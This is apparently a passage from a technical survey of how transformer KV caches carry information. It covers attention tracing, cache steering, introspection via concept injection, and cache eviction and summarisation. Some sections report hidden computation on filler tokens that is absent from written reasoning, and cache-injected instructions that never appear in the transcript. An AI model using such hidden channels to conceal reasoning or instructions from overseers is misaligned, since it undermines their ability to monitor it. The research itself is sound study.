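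Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether the model spreads features across heads. When they allowed each feature to use only one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They took this as moderate evidence that it does. A year later, Luger and colleagues still suspected this but knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. The transcoder result shows that combining heads gives a more compact description, but it doesn't identify a particular behaviour that is visible only across several heads.

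To explain attention patterns, Jermyn and colleagues matched query features with key features one to one. The method had trouble reproducing the patterns accurately. Nearly all of the contribution came from about a thousand features for induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of something and repeating what followed it.

In July 2025 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues published a more successful method in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual vectors at both positions as sums of features. If the features at the query position have strengths $f_a$ and directions $u_a$, and those at the key position have strengths $g_b$ and directions $u_b$, then

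$$s_{pj} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\,\left(u_a W_Q W_K^\top u_b^\top\right)$$

The approximation leaves out a bias and whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. Each term corresponds to one pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs that raised the score most.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The heads that carried the name to the second "Aunt" matched features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from the keys of "Sally" in 3 to 10% of the heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead. They hadn't changed the values at "Sally", so the name was still available, but the queries no longer matched its keys well enough to retrieve it.

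They also asked Claude whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that Claude first recalled a banana's colour and then compared it with the one in the question.

The method explains the score for one pair of positions at a time, but an attention weight also depends on the scores of all the competing positions, which researchers still have to inspect by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, such as one for semantic categories.

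Naming a head after one task can also mislead. Researchers had studied a head in Haiku that helps measure line width. Luger and colleagues found that it also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Among years, it attends strongly only to those from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention maps nor the feature pairs had shown this limit.

### How keys and values differ

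RoPE rotates only the keys, which also tend to be larger than the values. In *More for Keys, Less for Values*, Hariri, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) rounded both to two bits per number. In Llama 3.3 70B, the average squared error on a set of exam questions was 4.88 for keys and 0.11 for values. On grade-school maths problems, accuracy was 75.2% with four bits for keys and two for values, but 54.7% with two for keys and four for values.

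This doesn't show that keys contain more information. An error in a key changes the score, and the softmax takes the exponential of that score. In the "dogs" example, adding 1 to the first number of the key raises the word's contribution from 0.34 to 0.78, while adding 1 to the second number of the value raises it only to 0.46.

### Changing the cache to steer the model

We can test whether cached entries influence the output by editing them. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, tried to make models reason step by step. They wrote pairs of prompts whose worked examples either included the reasoning or gave only the answers. They averaged the differences between the keys and values at the last token, and added the result to a new prompt's cache at the same place in every layer:

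$$K^* = K + c_k S_k \qquad V^* = V + c_v S_v$$

One edit after prefill is enough, because every later token can attend to the changed entries. The edit reliably made answers longer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average answer grew from 156 to 297 tokens. Accuracy on a set of science questions rose by between 1 and 5 percentage points in all six models in the main test. On maths problems, accuracy rose slightly in four models and fell in two. When the models sampled their answers, maths accuracy fell slightly in five.

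In a test on Llama 3.2 1B, edits worked best at strengths of about 0.3 for keys and 6 for values. *Knowledge Packs* (Pustovit, 2026) found an even sharper contrast. Editing keys at a strength of 1 left only 27% of outputs coherent. Adding the difference between careful and careless code examples to the values alone raised Qwen3-8B's defensive programming score from 0.60 to 1.93 on a scale from 0 to 9, and all the code was syntactically valid. At a strength of 3, only 20% of the edited model's outputs were valid. Putting the examples in the prompt instead raised the score to 3.67.

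Pustovit blames RoPE, because adding keys from different positions combines different rotations. That may be part of the reason, but Belitsky and colleagues also combined keys from prompts of different lengths, and small edits did little harm. The exponential in the softmax could explain why larger edits to keys are so destructive, but neither experiment separates the two possible causes.

Pustovit also edited a third of the layers at a time. In Qwen, editing the middle third produced the whole effect, while editing the last third barely changed the score. These results show where an added difference can influence the model's style, but an unedited model may store style elsewhere.

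Researchers can also add new entries to the KV cache. In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run an instruction through the model separately and make its keys and values available to selected heads in a few layers. The instruction never appears in the conversation transcript. Its effect depends on how well each query matches its keys, unlike the effect of a vector added to the residual stream.

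They tested this on conversations in which the model had to change its style partway through. On Qwen3-30B, the added cache entries scored 0.82 for following the new style over the old one, compared with 0.44 for an instruction in the prompt and 0.53 for steering the residual stream. The judged quality of the answers was lower with the added entries than with prompting, at 7.8 against 8.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering the residual stream did slightly better than the added entries. Hints for physics problems worked better as cache entries than as text, with average scores of 76.9% and 75.4%, but for difficult maths problems text did better, at 67.3% against 63.8%.

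## Does information that is not in the text pass from one token to the next?

The text determines everything in an unmodified model's KV cache, but the cache contains information that isn't stated in the text. A model may compute something at one token that it needs only several tokens later. If so, it may have learned to do this because it helps predict the later tokens, or the result may be a by-product of predicting the next one. A model could use such a result without being able to report on its earlier states.

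### Preparation or by-product?

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, named two possible explanations. "Pre-caching" means that a position computes something because later positions will need it, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. Under the "breadcrumbs" explanation, each position computes only what helps predict its own next token, and later positions benefit because they need much of the same information. For example, in "I like dogs because they", the model may record at "dogs" that the noun is plural. This would help it predict a verb such as "are" as the next word, so the model could record it even if the computation at "they" never used it.

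Ordinary training can produce both. Let $\ell_t$ be the error in predicting the token after position $t$. The gradient that training uses to adjust the residual vector at position $s$ has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_s} = \frac{\partial \ell_s}{\partial h_s} + \sum_{t>s} \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_s}$$

The term $\partial \ell_s / \partial h_s$ improves the prediction of the next token, and the sum makes the vector more useful to later positions. Wu and colleagues trained models without the sum ("myopically") and compared them with normally trained ones. If the myopic model predicts text almost as well, pre-caching contributes little.

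"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" found little pre-caching on ordinary text in models the size of GPT-2, meaning they rarely computed features that would help only with later tokens. It concluded that such models mostly leave breadcrumbs, which are features useful for the current token that also help with later ones. Pre-caching became more important in larger models. Even those were small by current standards, so the trend matters more than the amounts.

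*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined the same question in Gemma 2. Researchers can sometimes predict tokens several places ahead from a single residual vector. When the study trained linear maps to do this, the features it had identified as pre-cached contributed less than the others at every distance up to five tokens. It takes this as strong evidence that such predictions rely on breadcrumbs rather than pre-caching. However, a linear map trained to predict particular tokens would give little weight to a feature that is useful later without pointing to any one token, such as a running total.

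How far ahead a model computes also depends on what it has to write. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models on two artificial tasks. When the text followed a simple grammar, the internal state mostly contained information about the next few tokens, but when the model had to find a path through a network, the state still contained a lot of information about steps much further ahead.

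### Planning a rhyme

Rhymed verse is a good test because the last word of a line constrains the words before it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit".

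*What's the plan?* (2026) divides such planning into forward planning, in which the model represents the rhyme at the end of the first line, and backward planning, in which it chooses words in the second line that lead to that rhyme. Finding a rhyme in the activations isn't enough to show planning, because the model might not use it until the last word. The study reports implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and its observations about the circuits match those in Haiku.

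A plan at the line break can affect the rest of the line through the first word or through the line break's cached keys and values. Any effect on later words that the first word doesn't account for comes through the cache.

This still doesn't show whether the model computes some information specifically for use at later tokens. Knowing the last word helps predict the words that lead to it, so even training each position only on its own next token would encourage some planning.

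### Computing on meaningless tokens

Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, continues with 50 dots, and then asks for the answer. The dots add no information, but each has its own column in the grid, where the model can do more computation.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) report in *Reading Between the Dots* that researchers in 2023 replaced a model's written reasoning with dots and saw no benefit. Some recent models do benefit, without special training. Ryan Greenblatt found that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. Brauer and colleagues found similar gains in two large open models, which had to answer without writing any reasoning.

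| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one recalled fact | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give the last letter of a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet helped by similar amounts, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question didn't help, as we would expect from the causal mask.

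Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the additions in DeepSeek V3. The first fact was easiest to read at the early dots and the second at later ones, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were readable but the sum was missing, so the model had apparently recalled the facts but failed to add them.

One experiment tested whether DeepSeek uses these results by copying the keys and values at the filler positions from the run for one question into the run for a second. In 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking. DeepSeek gave that answer in only 13% of cases, perhaps because the answer position could still attend to the second question.

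These transplants might have carried the name of a person or an element rather than the number. A test with two facts makes this less likely. Transplanting all the filler moved the other question's answer up by 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the first fact's number was often readable moved it up by 65, while transplanting the remaining 41 moved it by 12. Transplants also worked for the equations, where the model has to calculate the intermediate value from the prompt.

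Filler gives a model more positions at which to compute, but it doesn't lengthen the chain of computation the way written reasoning does. A filler dot is the same token whatever the model has worked out, so it can't carry a result back to layer 0. In DeepSeek, the steps of the equations appeared in the same order across the layers as in a run without filler, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each step appeared just before the model wrote it.

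The computation at the dots looks like preparation for the answer, because predicting another dot requires no arithmetic. It could also result from training on ordinary text, where an answer often comes right after its question. A model that has learned to start computing the answer at every position after a question would do the same at a dot.

The effect depends on the task and the filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B and found that every kind of filler helped it count variables, but none helped with a set of arithmetic problems. On four-digit multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while lists of animals or fruits reduced it from about 91% to nearly zero. The study suggests that some fillers change what kind of text the model produces, so the model probably didn't lose its ability to multiply.

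### Can a model keep a secret choice?

In all these cases the hidden result follows from the text. But if a model makes a free choice, such as secretly picking a word for hangman, nothing in the conversation determines which word it should be.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then, in separate conversations, whether it was 1, 2 and so on. A model that picks one number and answers honestly must satisfy

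$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes to } i) = 1$$

For 11 of the models, the sum was below 0.05 because they almost always answered no, whichever number was in the question. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to the correct sum, at 1.09, but this seems to be a coincidence, because its sum was 2.18 with a range of 1 to 3 and 0.08 with a range of 1 to 20.

Huang and colleagues also ran a guessing game with 60 objects, in which they asked GPT-4o questions such as whether its object was heavier than a cat. The model got through 250 questions without contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. They attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stored object. But when they told the model at each step which object it had, it succeeded in only 21% of games, or 27.5% if they also supplied the correct rankings by size, weight and so on, so most of the contradictions must have had some other cause.

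Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. After four turns of the game, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked about one of five words that fitted the clues. The model passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed. Four open models passed in 2 to 12% of games. When the program kept the models' private reasoning from earlier turns in the context, they passed in 82 to 98%.

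Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model restricted to the public conversation can't do this reliably. Suppose the history $H$ fits two secret words, and the next guess $x$ requires a different reply for each. The model's reply comes from the distribution

$$y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H, x)$$

which doesn't depend on which of the two words is the secret. The reply can therefore be right for at most one of them.

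The proof assumes that either word could have been the secret after the same conversation, so it doesn't rule out a model that always picks "jazz" after a given text, stores that choice in its activations and answers accordingly. Such a model would pass the test, but the low scores suggest that the tested models haven't learned to do this.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows that two models almost always keep to a choice once it is in the context. He gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B a list of ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so none could have its own choice. When asked later, the models spread their answers over the ten options. If the prompt instead stated that their secret choice was number 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. They also kept to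 choices they had sampled themselves in about 99% of cases, once those choices were in the text.

The models had no trouble retrieving a choice that appeared in the tokens, so these failures don't show that the cache loses information. A later answer of "7" shows what the model favours after reading the final question, but doesn't by itself show that it had chosen 7 beforehand.

Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, go further and claim that a decision the model doesn't write down leaves no trace in the hardware. This is too strong, because Brauer and colleagues used the residual stream to recover numbers the model had never written.

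Kocakir and Ugurdag also played a number-guessing game against ChatGPT's voice mode. Its answers were inconsistent in all five games, with the first contradiction between the fourth and seventh turns. But consistent answers wouldn't have proved that it had a number, because a host without one could answer each guess as if it had just drawn a random number from those still possible. In their simulations, games against such a host took 5.92 guesses on average, the same as games against a host with a secret number.

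### Injecting a concept

Researchers can put information into the cache that the text doesn't determine, then test whether the model detects it. Lindsey (2025) introduced this method, called concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for "bread", for example, he recorded a Claude model's residual vector just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average vector for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, added the "bread" vector at one layer, and asked whether it detected anything.

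At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injection didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the reports.

Lindsey kept adding the vector while Claude answered, so this result doesn't show whether Claude used its earlier states. He tested this in another experiment by forcing Claude's reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asking whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called it an accident. When he injected the "bread" vector at positions before the forced word, Claude became more likely to say the word was intentional, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the same vector after the forced word had no similar effect. Claude's answer must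 therefore depend partly on keys and values from before the word.

He also asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their residual vectors moved towards that word as they wrote, but less so when he told them not to think about it. The instruction was in the prompt, but the copied sentence showed no sign of it.

### An injection that only the cache carries

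Pearson-Vogel and colleagues changed the method so that only the cache could carry the concept. They added a concept vector to layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers, while the model processed the first user message and a fixed reply. They then removed the vector, added a second message asking whether the model detected an injected thought, and supplied the start of its answer, "The answer is". They measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

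The text was identical with and without injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from the altered keys and values of the first turn.

With a plain description of the experiment, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document explaining how earlier states can reach later tokens, together with the abstract of Lindsey's study. With this document, the probability was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

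They also tested whether the model had information about the particular concept by giving it a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and reading its choice of number from layer 62 with the logit lens. Picking correctly every time would give $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits of information. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits, slightly more than it takes to narrow nine options to three. The prompt that raised detection to 39.9% gave 1.05 bits.

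The 1.66 bits are the highest result from 24 prompts, and accuracy varied widely between concepts. With that prompt, the model picked "programming" 99.9% of the time when it was the injected concept, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but it never picked "cats" or "bread". Even the weakest of the 24 prompts gave 0.52 bits, so finding some information doesn't depend on choosing the best prompt.

The logit lens also showed where the answer forms. The injection stopped at layer 42, but the probability of "yes" began to rise only around layer 48. It peaked near layer 60, at almost 100% in the best conditions, and fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The information about the concept rose and fell in a similar way, so most of the effect was not visible in the output.

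Pearson-Vogel and colleagues don't know why the signal fades. Post-training may discourage claims about inner states, or such claims may be rare in the training text. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a possible mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. Late "gate" features produce the answer "no" by default, and an injected concept activates earlier features that suppress them. Removing directions associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, though it also raised the false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. Nobody has yet shown that Qwen uses the same circuit.

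### Is this introspection?

The experiment shows that the cache carried information about the concept into the second turn. It is less clear whether the model introspected, because the injection might have changed its answer in some simpler way.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked this with control questions. On questions with obvious answers, such as whether the Earth is a planet, the injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. On questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability changed by up to 25.8 points. With several prompts, it changed more on these questions than on the one about injection. So the vectors seem to affect uncertain answers in general.

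They reply that the largest change on the injection question, 39.1 points, is bigger than any on the controls. They also replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length. Over 16 prompts, these raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. This rules out noise as the main cause, but a meaningful vector, say for "truth", could still shift any answer the model is unsure about. The test with the numbered list is better evidence, since a general push towards "yes" carries no information about which number to choose.

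The explanatory document's effect is also less impressive across models. The table shows accuracy with the plain description of the experiment. This accuracy is averaged over trials with and without injection, so guessing would give 50%.

| Model | No document | Document on introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

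With the document, Llama reported an injection in 97% of the trials without one. Even Qwen-32B did best, at 84%, when the prompt combined a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient with a page of meaningless Latin. It also did about as well when the prompt falsely said that the researchers had changed its weights. The document may therefore make the model more likely to answer yes without teaching it how to examine its cache. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that the results depend heavily on the prompt in ways they can't explain.

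Another possibility is that a model can detect that something is unusual but can't identify what. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of the coherent trials at the best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of the wrong concepts it named, 74.8% were "apple". If it had partial access to the content, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to the injected concept.

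They then made the model say the injected word before they asked the question. This helped it name the concept more than it helped it detect the injection, which suggests that naming and detection rely on different mechanisms. Their controls also give reason for caution, because with one of the most effective settings, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injection in itself more often than it made either of these claims.

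Pearson-Vogel and colleagues answer that noticing an anomaly isn't enough to pick the right concept from a list. A bias toward saying "death" wouldn't be enough either, because the model has to answer with a number, and the numbering changes from trial to trial. But the injected representation might merely persist in the cache and match the word "death" when the model reads the list. They accept that this is possible, and describe their finding as reporting on an intervention.

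Part of the disagreement is about what introspection means. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that everything a language model does uses its hidden states, so using them to answer a question can't be enough to count as introspection. The model must also represent the state as a state, much as some computer programs can inspect their own variables as well as calculate with them. The paper also found that models couldn't reliably tell a change to their activations from a matching change to their input. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that changing the input changes the activations too, so the model might detect both changes and confuse their source.

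*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a weaker definition, under which detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. Detecting an internal change counts as introspective access if the model's report depends on the change, doesn't rely on the model reading its own output, and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer.

Neither definition settles whether models can report on states that nobody has tampered with. vgel and colleagues argue that a model able to detect an injected concept can presumably access its ordinary activations too. This doesn't follow if the model detects injections because they are abnormal, since an ordinary state would have no abnormality to detect. In Lindsey's test, which is closer to normal use, the model has to judge whether a word forced into its response fits what it was about to say. But he still had to inject a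 vector to show that the answer depended on earlier activations, because without one the model could judge the word from the text alone.

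## What happens when part of the cache is removed or rebuilt?

If the KV cache contains the keys and values of every token in the text, anyone with the text and the weights can recompute it. To save memory or time, many programs delete some tokens' entries or copy entries from another context. The cache then no longer matches what the model would compute from the current text, because it depends partly on text that the model can no longer attend to.

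Suppose a model has added up the prices on a shopping list by the time it reaches the last item. If the program then deletes the cache entries for all the earlier items, the last item's keys and values may still encode the total. If the program also recomputes the last item's entries from the shortened list, they no longer encode that total.

| Operation | What the program does | What later tokens can still use |
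|---|---|---|
| Eviction | Deletes some tokens' entries | The other entries, with whatever they took from the deleted tokens |
| Masking | Keeps the entries but blocks attention to them | The same, until the program lifts the mask |
| Rolling window | Deletes the oldest entry for each new one | Recent entries, with traces of older tokens |
| Reuse in a new context | Copies a passage's entries | The passage, with whatever it took from its old context |
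| Summary, text only | Computes new entries from the summary | Only what the summary's wording conveys |
| Summary, entries kept | Deletes the old text's entries after the model has written the summary | The wording, and whatever its entries took from the old text |

### Deleting entries

Eviction methods differ mainly in how they choose which tokens to keep. *BellowsKV* (2026) describes several. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, SnapKV those that the latest queries attend to, and StreamingLLM the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Attention then covers only the set $R$ of retained positions, as *MomentKV* (2026) explains. In terms of the original weights, a head's result becomes

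$$\text{head}_p = \frac{\sum_{j \in R} \alpha_{pj}\, v_j}{\sum_{j \in R} \alpha_{pj}}$$

If the deleted tokens had 10% of the attention weight, every remaining weight grows by a factor of 1.11. Deleting a start marker with 84% of the weight makes the others grow more than sixfold, so most methods always keep the first tokens.

Masking sets the attention scores of selected positions to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights zero. This has the same immediate effect as deleting their cache entries, but the entries stay in memory and the program can unmask them later.

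### Does the fact disappear with its source?

In *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, Cai and Cai (2026) gave models a history in which one event set register S to "online" and a later event stated only that register M mirrors S. They computed the cache for the whole history, withheld the first event's entries, and asked for the state of M. Qwen3-8B could still answer "online", and its answer changed to "offline" when they changed the withheld event.

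They compared pairs of histories that differed only in the withheld event. When the answer changed, it followed that event 99 times and never went the opposite way. But in a repeat with 256 pairs, the answer depended on the withheld event in only 131.

Qwen's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the later event. It was 94% when the later event was "made consistent with" the earlier result, but 52%, about chance, when the event was "written from" that result. A linear probe recovered the state from the later event's cached values with at least 99% accuracy under all 16 wordings, even when the model didn't use that information. With four or eight possible states, the model's accuracy fell towards chance, and it never recovered a three-digit number. In real conversations, Cai and Cai found no sign that later mentions carried the withheld value.

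The later entries can also contain a conclusion drawn from the missing fact. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) used a rule that an order can be cancelled only if its status is "pending". After the model processed the text, Li changed the status to "shipped" and recomputed only the keys and values of the status. The model still decided to cancel. Recomputing everything after the status gave the correct decision.

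In another test, Li left the status unchanged and altered one word of the rule, which reversed the correct action. Copying the later entries from this run into the original one also reversed the decision, so those entries held more than a copy of the status. A few positions, mostly punctuation and line breaks, accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen3 and Llama models, copying the eight most influential positions reproduced 74 to 79% of the change, while copying eight random ones reproduced at most 3.5%. The old conclusion matters less if the model reasons in writing before it decides. When Qwen3-8B did so, it looked up the status again, and updating the status alone was enough to change the decision.

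### Masking a source compared with rebuilding what follows

When a program deletes text and recomputes the rest, both the contents and the positions of the later entries change. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated these two changes in *Positions Are Not Facts*, using 600 histories in which some facts are later updated. In one history, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then makes Stanton the creator, so the creator's employer changes from Dark Horse to Pixar.

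They masked the outdated records and then tried two further changes. In one, they rebuilt all the later entries at their original positions, with the outdated records still masked. In the other, they removed the masked entries and rotated the later keys to new positions, but left the later entries otherwise unchanged.

| Model | Question about | Masked only | Later entries rebuilt | Later entries moved |
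|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Earlier facts | 74.0% | 32.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Earlier facts | 80.2% | 60.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Earlier facts | 82.3% | 44.8% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Current facts | 86.3% | 93.7% | 84.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Current facts | 66.3% | 69.7% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Current facts | 84.2% | 95.7% | 82.5% |

Moving the entries had little effect, but rebuilding them lowered accuracy on questions about earlier facts by 20 to 41 percentage points. Masking a source therefore doesn't remove the fact. The entries computed while the source was visible still help the model answer questions about it, and in both Qwen models they also interfere with answering questions about the present.

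Masking can also remove more than intended. Zhou and colleagues gave models records such as "Duration = 12 hours", then a new duration of 18 and an instruction to use the earlier unit. Hiding the whole first record made all eight models favour the new number over the old one more strongly, but six gave fewer complete answers. Some left out the unit, while two Gemma models usually gave the right quantity and then failed to stop. With only the old number hidden, all eight models answered every question completely.

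Removing a passage's influence exactly requires recomputing every token after it. For a 100-token passage near the start of a 32,000-token text, that is almost the whole text. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation. It replaces only the passage's entries with learned ones that counteract the passage's effect. In a test with two numbers stored under the same name, the model almost always returned the one that had not been erased. The later entries still reflect the erased number, so the method corrects the model's behaviour but does not restore the state it would have had without that number.

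### A cache that keeps only recent tokens

A rolling cache holds a fixed number of entries, $W$. Once it is full, the program deletes the oldest entry each time it adds a new one. This changes the output of a model with full attention, but not of one whose layers already attend only to the last $W$ tokens, as Gemma's local layers do.

Either way, information can travel further than the window. Attention in one layer can move it up to $W-1$ positions, and the next layer can move it again, so after $L$ layers the greatest distance is

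$$L\,(W-1)$$

For Gemma 3 4B's 29 local layers alone, this is 29 × 1,023 = 29,667 positions, though a trained model may not carry useful information that far.

*Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) tests this with a cache of 512 tokens. A text gives a secret code, continues with filler and then asks for the code. The paper compares the rolling cache with a cache recomputed from the last 512 tokens alone. It scores the model's choice among four codes, so guessing gives 25%. Just after the code's own entry became unreachable, accuracy with the rolling cache was 32% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 47% for Qwen2.5 3B, 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, 97% for Mistral 7B and 100% for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta. With the recomputed cache, accuracy was close to chance.

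These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The model processed most of the roughly ten-token question while the code was still in the cache, so it could have retrieved the code then and kept it for a few more tokens.

Another experiment avoids this problem by removing the code at least 32 tokens before the last window begins, well before the question. An instruction near the start specifies which marker will come before the code. With fewer than 512 filler tokens between the instruction and the code, Glimmer answered correctly 95.4% of the time and Mistral 54.2%. With at least 512, they scored 62.9% and 39.9%, and the other three models stayed close to chance. Glimmer and Mistral were both originally designed with sliding-window attention, so they may have learned to pass information along. But the five models also differ in size and training, so the experiment can't show that this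 is the reason.

### Plain and conditioned caches

A passage's keys and values depend on the text before it. We call its cache *plain* if the model processed the passage alone and *conditioned* if it processed the passage after other text. Plain caches are useful for documents that many users ask about, because a program can compute each document's cache once and combine the caches as needed.

The program first has to correct the positions. If a key was computed at position $j$ and now belongs at $j'$, the program rotates it by the difference:

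$$k' = R(j'-j)\,k$$

Here $R(n)$ is RoPE's rotation for $n$ positions. Values don't need this step. In the first layer, the result is exactly what the model would have computed in the new context, because those entries depend only on the token and its position. From the second layer on, the entries lack the information that attention would have added from the text before the passage.

*InfoFlow KV* (Teng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested separately cached passages on questions that require facts from several passages. Qwen3-14B's score fell from 59.2 with full context to 30.6 with separate caches on HotpotQA, and from 51.6 to 11.6 on 2WikiMQA. When the 15% of tokens that the question attends to most were recomputed with access to the full context, the scores rose to 59.5 and 50.2. On questions about long stories, however, separate caches without recomputation did better than full context,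 with Qwen3-14B scoring 20.8 compared with 16.5.

Li also moved plain caches of reusable instructions into new contexts. Across twelve models, the resulting token scores had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.999 with those from full recomputation. An instruction that makes sense alone probably depends less on the preceding text than a passage that has to be connected with another.

Conditioned caches can preserve reasoning that the copied passage doesn't state. In *Log-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B work through questions in several rounds and saved the keys and values of its last response to each question. When the model later faced a new question, they gave it the three most relevant responses in one of three forms: conditioned keys and values, computed by processing the last response after the earlier rounds; plain keys and values, computed by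 processing it alone; or text. The table shows the percentage of new questions the model answered correctly with each form.

| Question set | No earlier responses | Text | Plain cache | Conditioned cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 27.0 | 30.7 | 28.7 | 32.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHop | 51.6 | 55.0 | 48.3 | 55.2 |
| GPQA | 18.5 | 18.5 | 19.3 | 30.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 41.3 | 42.0 | 40.7 | 42.3 |

The conditioned cache beat the plain one on all four sets, but on three of them it was at most 1.5 points better than text. The large gain on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, comes from only about 134 questions. Reusing a conditioned cache can also carry over unwanted influence from its original context.

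### Replacing reasoning with a summary

If an application replaces old messages with a summary and sends the new text to the model, it keeps only the summary's wording. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied a method that also keeps the summary's original keys and values. They trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary, called a memento, after each one. Once a summary is complete, the program deletes the block's entries from the cache. The model continues with the prompt, the summaries so far and the block it is writing.

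The training data came from 228,000 examples of written reasoning about maths, science and code. A language model rated how suitable each sentence boundary was for a division, an algorithm chose where to divide the text into blocks, and the language model then wrote and checked a summary of each block. Blocks averaged about 1,150 tokens and summaries 194. The models first learned the format with full attention, then trained with each block masked after its summary.

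The method cut the peak size of the cache by roughly half or more in the Qwen and Phi models. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B solved 72.6% of the problems, compared with 74.1% for a control model trained on the same reasoning without summaries. The gap was larger for Qwen3-8B, which solved 57.3% compared with 64.7% for its control, but further training with reinforcement learning raised its score to 64.9%.

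The model writes each summary while it can still attend to the block, so the summary's cache depends on the block. To test whether this matters, Kontonis and colleagues let Qwen3-8B write the summaries as usual, but after each one they discarded the whole cache and recomputed it from the prompt and the summaries alone. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

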